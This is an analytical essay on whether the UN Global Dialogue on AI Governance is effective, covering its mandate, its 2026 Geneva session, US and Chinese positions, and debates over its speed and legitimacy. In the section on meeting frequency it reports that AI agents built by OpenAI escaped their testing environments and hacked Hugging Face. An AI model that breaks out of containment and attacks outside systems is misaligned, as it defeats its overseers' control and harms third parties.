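# The debate over the effectiveness of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

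## What the Dialogue is, what it may decide, and what its first session produced

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly United Nations meeting on the civilian uses of artificial intelligence. It is open to every government, and companies, researchers and civil society groups take part as well. The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created it in August 2025. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and meets next in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. (The International Telecommunication Union, or ITU, the UN's agency for communications technology, held an "AI Governance Dialogue" of its own in 2025, which is a different event.)

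Governments had discussed AI rules before the Dialogue, but in smaller groups: the G7, the OECD club of mostly rich countries, and AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India. The text setting out the Dialogue's powers is four pages long. Critics see a talk shop without powers, too slow for the technology it discusses. Supporters think that rules written by a few countries will carry little weight with the rest, and that only the UN can include everyone.

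### What resolution 79/325 allows

In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they promised a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the terms for the two bodies by consensus in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

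Paragraph 4 of the resolution sets out the Dialogue's purpose, which is for governments and others to discuss international cooperation, share "best practices and lessons learned", and hold open and inclusive discussions on AI governance. The list does not include negotiating or making decisions. The stated aim is for AI to help meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and close digital divides between and within countries. The word "risks" occurs only once in the resolution, in the passage on the Scientific Panel, though safety comes first among the seven subjects listed for the Dialogue. The organisers of the Geneva session grouped these subjects into four themes. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, matches the subjects to the themes as follows.

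| Subject in paragraph 4 | Theme at Geneva |
|---|---|
| (a) Safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| (b) Gaps in capacity, including computing power and skills in developing countries | Bridging AI divides |
| (c) Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | AI opportunities and implications |
| (d) Interoperability: the fit between countries' rules, so that a test or document made for one can serve another | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
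| (e) Human rights | Human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight |
| (f) Transparency, accountability and human oversight, in line with international law | Human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight |
| (g) Open-source software, open data and open AI models | Bridging AI divides |

Paragraph 5 limits the Dialogue to one meeting a year of at most two days, held alongside an existing UN conference and alternating between Geneva and New York. Paragraph 6 schedules the first two meetings alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit in 2026 and the UN forum on science, technology and innovation for the development goals in 2027.

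For each session, the President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. They choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary (paragraph 7), which is the only document a session has to produce. Governments do not negotiate the summary, and it is not legally binding. Global Partners Digital thinks the lack of negotiation reduces its political weight. That seems right, but it is also why a summary appears at all, because 193 governments might argue for months over points of agreement that two ambassadors can write down themselves.

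The Assembly asked governments to agree on something of substance only in paragraph 8. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue are to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". The result feeds into the General Assembly's planned review of the Global Digital Compact (the Compact review) and into "further discussions". Agreement on which areas come first would still fall well short of a rule. The Assembly also did not specify what form the common understandings should take or what happens if the consultations fail.

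It also did not ask any state or company to act on the Dialogue's conclusions. It came closest in paragraph 9, which encourages UN agencies to consider the work of the Dialogue and the Panel when they help countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use, build and regulate AI (capacity-building).

The Dialogue has no new budget either. The Secretary-General is to arrange staff support "within existing resources and mandates" (paragraph 10), and four UN offices, including the ITU, run a joint secretariat. Voluntary, publicly declared donations from states, companies and foundations are to cover the rest, including travel for delegates from developing countries (paragraph 11), so the poorest countries' attendance depends partly on donors.

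The Dialogue has no mandate to discuss military AI. In the preamble, the Assembly limits the resolution and the activities of both bodies to "the non-military domain". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, nonetheless renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the Geneva session.

The Scientific Panel is the Dialogue's source of evidence. It has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Once a year the Panel publishes a report that has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It must present the report at the Dialogue, which is not required to respond.

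The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, brought its preliminary report to Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings briefing, lists the report's main findings. The United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The Panel also warned that by the time evidence of a harm is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The co-chairs deliberately did not say what governments should do, because they thought that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work.

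### The Geneva session

The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue at a meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The first Co-Chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They held thematic, regional and online consultations from January 2026. The United Nations reports eight months of preparation and 1,532 written submissions. According to Brookings, governments ranked capacity-building first in these submissions, while most other groups ranked safety first.

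Attendance figures differ between sources. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, also gives more than 4,200 participants, but from "nearly 170 States", and cites the UN's own list of questions and answers. Nobody has explained the gap. The higher figures may count everyone who registered and their home countries, while the lower ones count only official delegations. For governments, the figure of 163 looks the firmest, since the United Nations' *Global Dialogue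 on AI Governance* page also uses it. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states sat at the same table, but although all were invited, some 30 sent no delegation.

According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, Guterres set out four priorities in his opening address: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. Each of the four themes then had its own session. The United States took part at working level, through a White House science adviser who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

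Ministers and ambassadors had little time for their statements during the two-day meeting. The Co-Chairs' draft programme, posted as UNECA's *Global Dialogue draft theme and structures*, gave them an hour on the first morning. The programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the closing afternoon, shows another ninety minutes. That comes to less than a minute for each of the 163 delegations, though they could also speak in the thematic sessions, and many submitted written statements.

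UN officials launched an enlarged AI Resource Hub, an online directory of what UN bodies do on AI, on the closing afternoon. A UNESCO official told delegates that it lists 623 capacity-building initiatives, only 87 of which involve more than one UN body. The directory is useful, but it is hardly the Dialogue's achievement, because the Assembly had asked for the mapping in December 2025, in a separate resolution on the information society. The Assembly also asked the UN agencies to report to the Dialogue, which gives the yearly meeting a small supervisory role that resolution 79/325 did not provide for.

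Tammsaar had hoped for more. Geneva, he said in remarks that IT-Online carried, should "spark AI's San Francisco moment", presumably a reference to the 1945 conference that drew up the UN Charter. What he and López published on 8 September 2026 was an 18-page summary. It contains four "areas of emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

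- AI holds promise for development and for people's lives, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity and do not merely gain access.
- Lasting gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and in particular the protection of children from AI-related harms, need attention throughout the life cycle of an AI system.
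- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN, with its universal membership, offers "a distinctive convening platform".

The trouble with these points is roughly that it is hard to imagine a government voting against any of them. They contain no threshold, deadline or named duty. They are also the Co-Chairs' own interpretation of the discussion, and delegations were less united on human rights than the third point suggests. The scholars in EJIL: Talk! went through the delegations' statements and found no mention of human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for 134 developing countries and China. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all invoked international human rights law. Silence is weaker evidence than opposition, and all of these governments had accepted the inclusion of human rights in paragraph 4 a year earlier. Still,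 the omissions suggest that most developing countries would not start with human rights. The scholars expect more from universal access to AI technology, a recurring theme on which they think states could make real commitments.

López and Tammsaar acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). A negotiation would mostly be about these subjects.

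Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea are now responsible for narrowing those differences. On 16 October, the President of the General Assembly appointed them Co-Chairs for 2027. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) described the post as part of a UN effort to promote international cooperation on AI. Unlike their predecessors, the new Co-Chairs have to seek an agreement among governments as well as run a meeting.

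### When the review falls, and whether the Dialogue outlives it

Commentators give different dates for the Compact review, which is the deadline for the common understandings. Tanner and colleagues mistakenly have it coincide with the New York session in May 2027. In the Compact, as the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13* quotes it, member states placed the review in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation, a New York University institute, gives September 2027 as the date. The Assembly's reference to a "2027 high-level meeting", which appears in IISD's *UNGA adopts outcome of high level meeting on WSIS+20*, also points to the last four months of that year. But the review may come later than September, because governments have until then to settle the arrangements for the meeting and the 82nd session runs into 2028.

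It is less clear whether the Dialogue will survive the review. In paragraph 5 of the resolution, the Assembly decided to convene it "annually", with no end date. Participants at the Brookings discussion, whose names its rules keep confidential, said instead that the Dialogue has a mandate to convene "only once more", perhaps because paragraph 6 fixes where it will "initially" meet, in 2026 and 2027. They also said that the Panel has a three-year remit, but three years is the term of its members, not of the Panel itself.

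Under paragraph 12, the continuation of the terms of reference of the Dialogue and the Panel "may be considered and decided upon" at the Compact review. The word "may" leaves the Assembly free to decide nothing. If it decides nothing, one could argue from paragraph 5 that a third session follows in Geneva in 2028. One could also argue that the word "continuation" implies the terms do not continue automatically. The drafters did not settle the point, so the Dialogue has neither an expiry date nor a guaranteed third meeting, and the Panel is in the same position.

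### Four meanings of "effective"

People who disagree about whether the Dialogue is effective often judge it by different tests. If the test is making rules, the Dialogue fails, because under the resolution it cannot make any. At most, it can supply material for a rule adopted by another body, such as the General Assembly, a treaty conference or a national parliament.

States and companies can change their conduct without a new rule, so conduct has to be considered separately. Guterres's child safety pledge would count as a change in conduct if companies signed it and then altered their products, but the cause would be hard to trace. G7 leaders adopted their own declaration on protecting minors online in June 2026, three weeks before the Geneva session, and a company that makes its chatbot safer for children in 2027 may be responding to the G7, a court, or its customers.

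Shared understanding is closer to what the Assembly intended in paragraphs 4 and 8. It includes agreement on facts, which depends mostly on the Panel's work, and agreement on priorities, which the 2027 Co-Chairs have to help governments reach. A fair sign of success would be a text precise enough that some government might have rejected it.

The remaining test is whether the Dialogue gives a say to countries that other forums leave out. Attendance is part of the evidence, but a delegation can attend and change nothing, so it also matters whether those countries influenced the agenda and the texts. Supporters tie this to legitimacy, the standing of a body in the eyes of those it affects. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the analyst Joris de Mooij argues that the inclusiveness that gives the process its legitimacy also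 makes agreement on substance harder to reach. A forum that hears 163 delegations may therefore produce a common text with less substance.

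## The argument that the Dialogue is a talk shop and too slow

Critics who call the Dialogue a talk shop usually have several complaints: it cannot bind anyone, the countries with the most advanced AI will not commit to anything in it, it avoids the hardest subjects, and it meets too rarely to keep up with AI. These complaints need to be assessed separately because a critic can be right about one and wrong about another.

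### It cannot bind anyone

About three weeks after the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) described the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel as "mostly powerless". The London think tank expected them to help set the world's agenda on AI but saw no means of enforcing it. It also worried about funding for the UN office behind the secretariat, which would apparently depend on voluntary contributions, some from technology firms. Some experts doubted that the two bodies could then stay independent of those firms.

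Aneja and Gupta (2026), two researchers at Digital Futures Lab, were more impatient after the Geneva session. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they wrote that the UN lacks the legal authority to turn such talks into enforceable commitments. They added that researchers, civil society groups and affected communities had already documented many of AI's harms in earlier forums and had suggested remedies. If so, the world already had enough places to discuss these harms.

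The Dialogue might have had a slightly stronger mandate, but negotiators rewrote paragraph 8 twice in the summer of 2025, and it now calls for common understandings.

| Version of paragraph 8 | Who leads | What governments do | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, third draft, 24 June 2025 | Two facilitators whom the Assembly's President appoints | Hold consultations | A resolution on AI governance, adopted before the Compact review |
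| UN General Assembly, fourth draft, 17 July 2025 | The facilitators of the Compact review | Hold negotiations | A declaration that companies and other groups could also endorse |
| UN General Assembly, adopted text, 26 August 2025 | The Co-Chairs of the 2027 Dialogue | Hold consultations | Common understandings, in no specified form |

According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, the plan for a resolution was contentious, and replacing the declaration was the most significant change between the fourth draft and the final text.

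The loss is easy to exaggerate, because Assembly resolutions on a subject like this are recommendations and none of the three versions would have bound any state. Governments did give up a formal text in the Assembly's name, adopted before a scheduled event. They also dropped the clause that would have let companies endorse the declaration. This clause may have been more valuable than the formal text, since critics could have reminded a company of what it had signed.

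The usual reply is that a text can influence states without binding them. Chatham House made this point in the same article, hoping for new norms that "can still be powerful". A modest example came from Geneva, where the Maldives' minister told delegates that his country had completed an AI readiness assessment with UNESCO and set up a national AI centre, according to the United Nations transcript. UNESCO designed these assessments to help governments apply its non-binding 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

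But the Maldives has about half a million people and does not build the most advanced AI models. The United States, which builds most of them, has a less encouraging record. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what the United States had supported: the OECD's AI principles in 2019, the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, which it led. By September 2025 the United States was rejecting global governance of AI outright. Non-binding norms seem to work best on governments that already want help following them.

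A binding alternative is not readily available, however. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, thinks binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the present political climate. Signing a treaty also doesn't guarantee that a state will implement it. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), an attendee's account of the Geneva session, notes the complaint that many African states sign treaties and then fail to implement them at home.

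### The leading AI powers will not commit

The United States and China together hold about 90% of the supercomputing power the Panel counted, so a forum that neither took seriously would reach little of the industry.

On 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed the UN Security Council. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes him as rejecting all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". According to CSIS, no other country pushed back in this way, and the United States stayed away from the launch. CSIS concluded that the rejection "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance", because meaningful global governance is difficult without the country that leads the technology.

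In February 2026 the United States forced a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's 40 members. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The result shows how isolated the United States was, but it does not measure support for the Dialogue. The vote concerned the Panel's members, Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. During the session, the American delegate called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", although her government had let the resolution that created them pass by consensus less than six months earlier.

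In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi the same month, Kratsios (2026) listed the Dialogue among the forums that maintain "a general atmosphere of fear" and said that AI governance "must be local". He also advised countries against joining efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

That last phrase combines two opposing objections. Aneja and Gupta complain that the UN governs AI too little, while Washington's main objection is that the UN should not govern AI at all. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* summarises the US position as being that the UN is the wrong venue and countries should keep control of their own policies. Giving the Dialogue real powers would satisfy Aneja and Gupta but do what Washington fears. American hostility therefore helps explain why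 the Dialogue is weak, but it does not support the complaint that the Dialogue ought to be stronger.

US opposition may be faint evidence that talk matters. In September 2026, Kratsios warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A government that expected the talk to lead nowhere would have less reason to worry about that. But opposing the UN carries little political risk for the administration at home, and it may object on principle to forums it considers harmless.

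US opposition is partial. In June 2026 a State Department official saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The United States also spoke in Geneva, so Aneja and Gupta's description of it as "peripheral" is more accurate than their reference to its "absence". The United Nations transcript for 7 July contains a statement by Katie Strickland, the White House adviser, and Richardson summarises the same speech. Strickland spoke between the ministers of Bahrain and Singapore, who noticeably outranked her. She argued that industry knows where AI is heading and government does not, so only voluntary cooperation between them is agile enough to keep AI secure. She offered to share American technology but made no commitment to the Dialogue's work.

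China has been much warmer. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, told the Dialogue that the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He also said that countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. CSIS sees self-interest in this, since rules made by international consensus would dilute American influence while China gained prestige. That is plausible, but self-interested support can still be real. A better test than motive is whether China would accept a limit on its own developers, and the ministry's account of Jia's remarks contains no such offer.

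In *The Internet Had a North Star*, the internet policy analyst Konstantinos Komaitis (2026) describes the two powers as "technically in the room" in Geneva but strikingly reluctant to make collective commitments. He seems right about their reluctance, even if he understates how differently they treat the UN.

The United States and China also have their own international groups. Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. At its second summit, in June 2026, the State Department's Jacob Helberg proposed "innovation sovereignty", built on partnerships among free-market economies, instead of a global framework, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Ten new partners brought the number of signatories to 24. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation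 Organization, which China had proposed.

Neither Pax Silica nor the Chinese organisation has shown that it can do what the Dialogue cannot. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the Brookings discussion questioned what Pax Silica has to offer without a public roadmap, and thought the Chinese organisation was more about optics than clear commitments. The Chinese organisation has no Western members and few African ones. Governments also take part in more than one venue. El Salvador, for example, joined Pax Silica shortly before its ambassador co-chaired the Geneva session. The venues are more likely to compete for money and officials' time. The State Department has advertised Pax Silica agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, while the Dialogue relies on existing UN budgets and donations.

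### It leaves out the hardest subjects

Governments excluded military AI on purpose. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, negotiators explicitly limited the draft resolution to civilian AI in June 2025. In the next draft, three weeks later, they extended that limit to the activities of the Dialogue and the Panel. The UN addresses military AI on a separate track, which includes the General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*.

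The division is clear in principle, but Chatham House asked how the Dialogue would treat technology with both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help an army break into them. Before the session, Komaitis warned in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* (2026) that avoiding security would make the Dialogue "largely irrelevant", because governments now see advanced models, chips and computing power as instruments of national power.

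The mandate does not explain the other gaps, because the Assembly's list of subjects includes human rights and accountability, which left delegates free to discuss surveillance and the power of large companies. Aneja and Gupta still found domestic surveillance largely missing. They write that corporate responsibility did come up, but seldom in a way that showed who was responsible for what. In the transcript of the ministers' statements, for example, Chad's minister complained that the development of AI rests in the hands of very few, but named no company. Komaitis explains the gaps by saying that the Dialogue "self-censored" to preserve diplomatic harmony.

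He has some sympathy for the restraint, because the UN is one of the few places where rivals still meet, and keeping them there often means avoiding the issues most likely to divide them. But he thinks the disagreements then move to national capitals, company boardrooms and small-group negotiations, where fewer countries have a voice and the public sees less.

Komaitis also recalls the first meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in 1985, which produced no grand agreement but showed that rivals can start talking before they trust each other. The example supports early contact between rivals, but it hardly supports avoiding the subject of their rivalry, since Reagan and Gorbachev discussed nuclear weapons, the most dangerous issue between them.

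It is also doubtful that avoiding contentious issues has achieved much. The United States accepted a resolution that left out military AI and weakened paragraph 8, then still called the Dialogue an overreach. It did send a speaker to Geneva, and it might have boycotted a Dialogue with a wider remit, but one working-level speech is little to gain from such large concessions. In September 2026, the Security Council discussed the possible loss of human control over AI, and both powers attended. As permanent members, they had strong reasons to be there, so the same may not hold for a forum that governments can ignore with few consequences.

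### It meets once a year

UN officials concede much of the complaint about speed. In the UN transcript of the session *AI opportunities and implications*, a senior official of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, told delegates that new models appear "not in years but in months" and that no government, company or international organisation can match this pace alone. The Stimson Center's *AI on the agenda* traces the problem to the UN's procedures, many of which date from "an era of telegrams".

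The Panel's doubling time of roughly four to seven months for what Tanner and colleagues call "software task capacity" allows a rough calculation. If capacity means the length of task that an agent can complete, and the trend holds, then over the ten months between the Geneva and New York sessions it grows by

- 2^(10/7), or about 2.7 times, if it doubles every seven months;
- 2^(10/4), or about 5.7 times, if it doubles every four months.

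An agent that could complete an eight-hour task during the Geneva session would therefore be able to complete a task of roughly 22 to 45 hours by the time delegates meet again. At the same rates, task length would grow by a factor of about 12 to 76 over the 25 months between the resolution's adoption and September 2027, the earliest the Compact review can begin.

These numbers measure a single skill, and a task five times as long does not call for five times as much governance. Much of what developing countries asked for in Geneva, such as electricity, computing power and trained staff, changes slowly, and a yearly meeting can follow it well enough. The calculation counts most against the Dialogue when the subject is safety, because delegates in New York will be discussing systems that did not exist when the Co-Chairs wrote their summary.

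An incident in July 2026, the month of the Geneva session, offers a more concrete test of how quickly the UN can respond. AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Scientific Panel examined the breach in a thematic brief published as the General Assembly opened in September. The Assembly had allowed the Panel to issue such briefs between annual reports when it sees a need.

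On 23 September, at France's initiative, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that Bengio spoke, along with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Around the same time, the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. The Dialogue could do nothing comparable because the Assembly did not provide for an emergency session.

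However, the faster bodies did not settle much. The Council's meeting was a briefing, in which the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance. The US–China deal may have resulted more from earlier diplomacy than from the breach. The episode also does not support Strickland's argument that AI security should be left to voluntary cooperation because it is more agile, since the agents came from one of the leading companies, which presumably knew more about them than any government did.

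A fairer test of the Dialogue than its speed is whether what governments agree in 2027 will still fit the technology a few years later. Speed of reaction to a flood would be a similarly poor way to judge a climate conference. An understanding about what counts as a serious AI incident, and whom a government should tell about one, could outlast several generations of models, unlike a list of worries based on the systems of mid-2026.

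The calendar does matter here. The Panel can keep the evidence current through its briefs, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments have no comparable way to revise their common understandings, because the Assembly has not yet decided whether the Dialogue will continue after the review.

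## The argument that the Dialogue builds legitimacy by including every country

Supporters of the Dialogue argue that countries are more likely to follow AI rules they helped to shape, and that only the UN gives every country the chance to help shape them. They rarely deny that the Dialogue is slow and cannot bind anyone.

Legitimacy can mean two things here, which the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished in *Governing in Europe* (1999). A body gains input legitimacy when its decisions reflect the wishes of the people who live under them, and output legitimacy when it solves their problems. An elected town council that never repairs the roads has input legitimacy but little output legitimacy, while a competent central bank may have the reverse.

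Supporters mostly claim that the Dialogue has input legitimacy, which comes from who takes part, while critics complain about its results, so both sides could be right. But supporters also expect governments to cooperate more readily if they have a say in the rules, which would eventually improve the results. That would happen only if a seat at the UN gave countries real influence and their goals were compatible.

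### Rules made by a few countries

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (2026), he writes that many of the countries that pushed for the Dialogue value it for its legitimacy. Some are still trying to correct older rules they had little part in writing. They want a UN tax convention because they consider the OECD's plan for dividing up taxing rights unfair, and a borrowers' platform to counter a debt system that creditors largely run. They want to take part in AI governance early so that they don't have to correct its rules later.

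The tax example also counts against the argument. Some 140 countries and territories took part in the OECD-led tax talks, formally as equals, but many developing countries still disliked the result. Inclusion evidently wasn't enough to satisfy them, and it may not be enough in the Dialogue either.

The rest of the world also probably would not ignore rules made by a few countries. Oweke expects that if the UN fails, powerful states will compete to spread their own models of AI governance and other countries will adopt them. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* describes African states negotiating one by one with the dominant regulatory blocs. A firm in Nairobi that sells an AI system in Europe has to follow EU law, whatever it thinks of how the EU made that law. Market power can spread a rule that lacks legitimacy, but it is less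 useful where a government could quietly refuse to cooperate, for example by not reporting an AI incident.

When the General Assembly created the Dialogue in August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. He added that the group's flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had retreated on capacity-building or meaningful participation. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN was still relevant, and expected developing countries in particular to benefit from shared knowledge and experience. The statements are compatible, but the Group of 77 wanted a part in shaping the rules, while the EU, which already had its own AI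 law, mostly described an exchange of knowledge.

A more concrete sign of mistrust came in September 2026, during a debate about slowing the development of the most advanced AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported the idea but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Pakistan could see a limit that a few rich countries designed for safety as a way to keep latecomers out. Supporters of the Dialogue can reasonably argue that Pakistan would find such a limit easier to accept if it had helped to write it.

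### Only the UN includes everyone

The membership figures support this claim. The G7 has seven members and the OECD has 38, while 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit in 2023. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 UN AI Advisory Body report that recommended a policy dialogue and a scientific panel, compared seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. India tried to give the global South more of a voice at its 2026 summit, but each summit's host decides whom to invite. Brookings' *Should the UN govern global AI?* also argues that the UN has an essential role because the UN can bring together more nations than the OECD or the G7.

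Guterres overstated the Dialogue's novelty when he said that it gives every country a seat at the table "for the first time", as quoted in ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The Dialogue is the first such forum under the General Assembly, but the UN had already brought nearly every country together on AI in 2021, when UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics.

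De Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation concedes that universal membership makes it hard for countries to get beyond the lowest common denominator. If every government has to accept a text, no point in it can be stronger than the least willing government allows, and adding another government can only lower that limit or leave it unchanged.

This logic depends on governments settling each point separately, but in practice they can trade. A government that wants safety rules can offer help with computing power to governments that need it, if they accept the rules in return. The range of subjects in the Dialogue's mandate might therefore help governments reach an agreement, even though it makes the discussions diffuse.

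UNESCO's recommendation is some evidence that a universal text can be specific. Its member states agreed that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, which is more specific than anything in the Co-Chairs' four areas of convergence. But the text was easy to accept because it was non-binding, and some member states kept using AI for large-scale surveillance. The United States was also outside UNESCO at the time, so the negotiators did not need its consent.

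The General Assembly could instead adopt a stronger text by majority vote, which is how it appointed the Scientific Panel. The governments that lost the vote could then say the text was not theirs, which is the complaint universal membership was supposed to prevent.

### Whether a seat brings influence

In its release, the ITU promises developing countries "full standing to shape outcomes". The best evidence for this comes from the written submissions made before the Geneva meeting. Aneja and Gupta report that over half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The organisers also asked participants how to structure the Dialogue and what it could add to existing initiatives.

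Asia and Africa's share of participation, over half, is roughly what equal participation by country would produce, since they contain more than half of the UN's member states. It is less than equal participation by population would produce, because over three-quarters of the world's people live there. Asia also includes China, Japan and South Korea, which are already established in AI. Even so, no G7 or OECD process could draw on such a range of countries.

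The ITU also reports a consensus that the process should continue, based on more than 500 submissions that asked for it. Those submissions make up about a third of the total. The rest may not have raised the question, and people who respond to a UN consultation are probably more likely than most to want another one.

A submission may not influence a decision. Komaitis argues that the UN confused consultation with collaboration. He describes consultation as an occasional invitation to take part, and collaboration as a lasting share of the responsibility. In Geneva, governments kept the power to decide and everyone else advised. He would judge inclusion by who shapes the agenda and the outcome. Komaitis writes that when developing countries raised infrastructure, computing power and skills, they received polite acknowledgement, but these concerns were largely left out of the main governance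 discussions.

The written agenda suggests the opposite. Two of the four Geneva themes dealt with AI's opportunities and with closing AI divides, and Aneja and Gupta complain that the organisers placed them ahead of safety and human rights. Capacity also appears in the first two of the Co-Chairs' four areas of convergence. However, attendance in Geneva probably does not explain this emphasis, because developing countries had secured a place for capacity-building in the resolution a year earlier by negotiating as a bloc in an Assembly where they hold a majority. Research ICT Africa recommends a similar approach for the Dialogue. It sees an opening for African delegations if they arrive with a joint position based on the African Union's AI strategy and national institutions then carry out what the delegations agree.

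Komaitis would also share power with companies and civil society. His model is the internet, where engineers wrote the standards, companies built the services and governments set broad policy. AI rules might work better if model developers helped write them. But this could conflict with the kind of inclusion that developing countries want. In the General Assembly, Chad and the United States each have one vote. If the leading AI companies also had a formal say in decisions, much of the added power would go to firms from the two countries that already dominate the industry.

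Civil society groups have a different problem, since a government's delegation may not speak for them. After Geneva, five coalitions reported that women and Indigenous Peoples were insufficiently represented and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they asked for help with visas, more speaking roles and clearer notice for speakers. At a follow-up meeting on 8 July, several organisations said they had had no chance to engage and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation had warned of a similar problem in January, when its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) advised against two days of scripted national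 statements.

These groups would benefit from more access, but the Co-Chairs largely confirmed what they said. At the same meeting, López acknowledged that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language barriers, and said that the regional consultations had helped. Tammsaar acknowledged criticism that the Dialogue could not accommodate every member state, and mentioned efforts to pay for travel. Visas may become a bigger obstacle in 2027, because foreign delegates to New York will need them from the US government, which is the most hostile to the Dialogue.

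### Whether the participants want compatible things

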